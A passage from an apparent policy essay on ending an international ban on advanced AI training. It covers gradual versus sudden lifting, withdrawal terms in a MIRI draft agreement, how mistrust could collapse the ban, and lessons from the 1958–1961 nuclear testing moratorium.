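The last column assumes that each year before the ban, chips grew 2.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold, or about 7.8-fold together. So even the larger jump is much less than the ten years of progress that the ban prevented. But it would happen all at once, so nobody could learn from the models in between.

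The usual reply is that governments strong enough to keep the ban could also lift it slowly. They would already have inspectors, a register of chips and a legal ceiling on training. They could allow a threefold increase in effective computation, spend six months studying the new models, and then decide whether to allow another. Three such steps would cover the 19-fold jump in a year and a half, and five would cover the 170-fold jump in two and a half years. Governments could also make the jump smaller by limiting chip production during the ban.

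This reply is convincing if the ban ends by agreement. Over several decades, though, either country could change its leaders, its alliances or its opinion of the danger. People who have run war games of a shutdown say the shutdown often broke down.

### If the ban collapses

Under the MIRI draft, a country could leave after giving 12 months' notice that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build ASI, the remaining members could still sabotage or attack the project.

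These terms might hold back a small country, but the United States or China could keep its chips and expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. The two great powers would have to accept such measures before either wanted to leave.

The ban could collapse even if both governments still preferred it. In the earlier example with a 40% danger, each government needs to be 68% sure that the other is keeping its word. Suppose both start out 80% sure, and a disputed inspection lowers this to 60%. Each should then restart its research, and each will take the other's restart as proof that it was right to doubt. The United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of cheating.

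The pause in nuclear testing shows how quickly a race can resume. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union prepared in secret to resume, and began testing again in September 1961. The United States followed within two weeks. Within three months of resuming, the Soviet Union had exploded dozens of bombs, including the largest in history.

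AI developers could restart almost as fast, because the chips would already be in data centres. Neither side would know how much forbidden research the other had done, so each would have a reason to skip safety tests in case it was behind. In a planned restart, each side could see the other's training runs and share what it learned about alignment.

Governments could make a collapse less dangerous by agreeing beforehand that, if one happens, they will keep the incident channel open, publish the safety research, and tell each other about their largest training runs, even if those runs are no longer limited. Less than two years after the nuclear powers resumed testing, they signed a 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.
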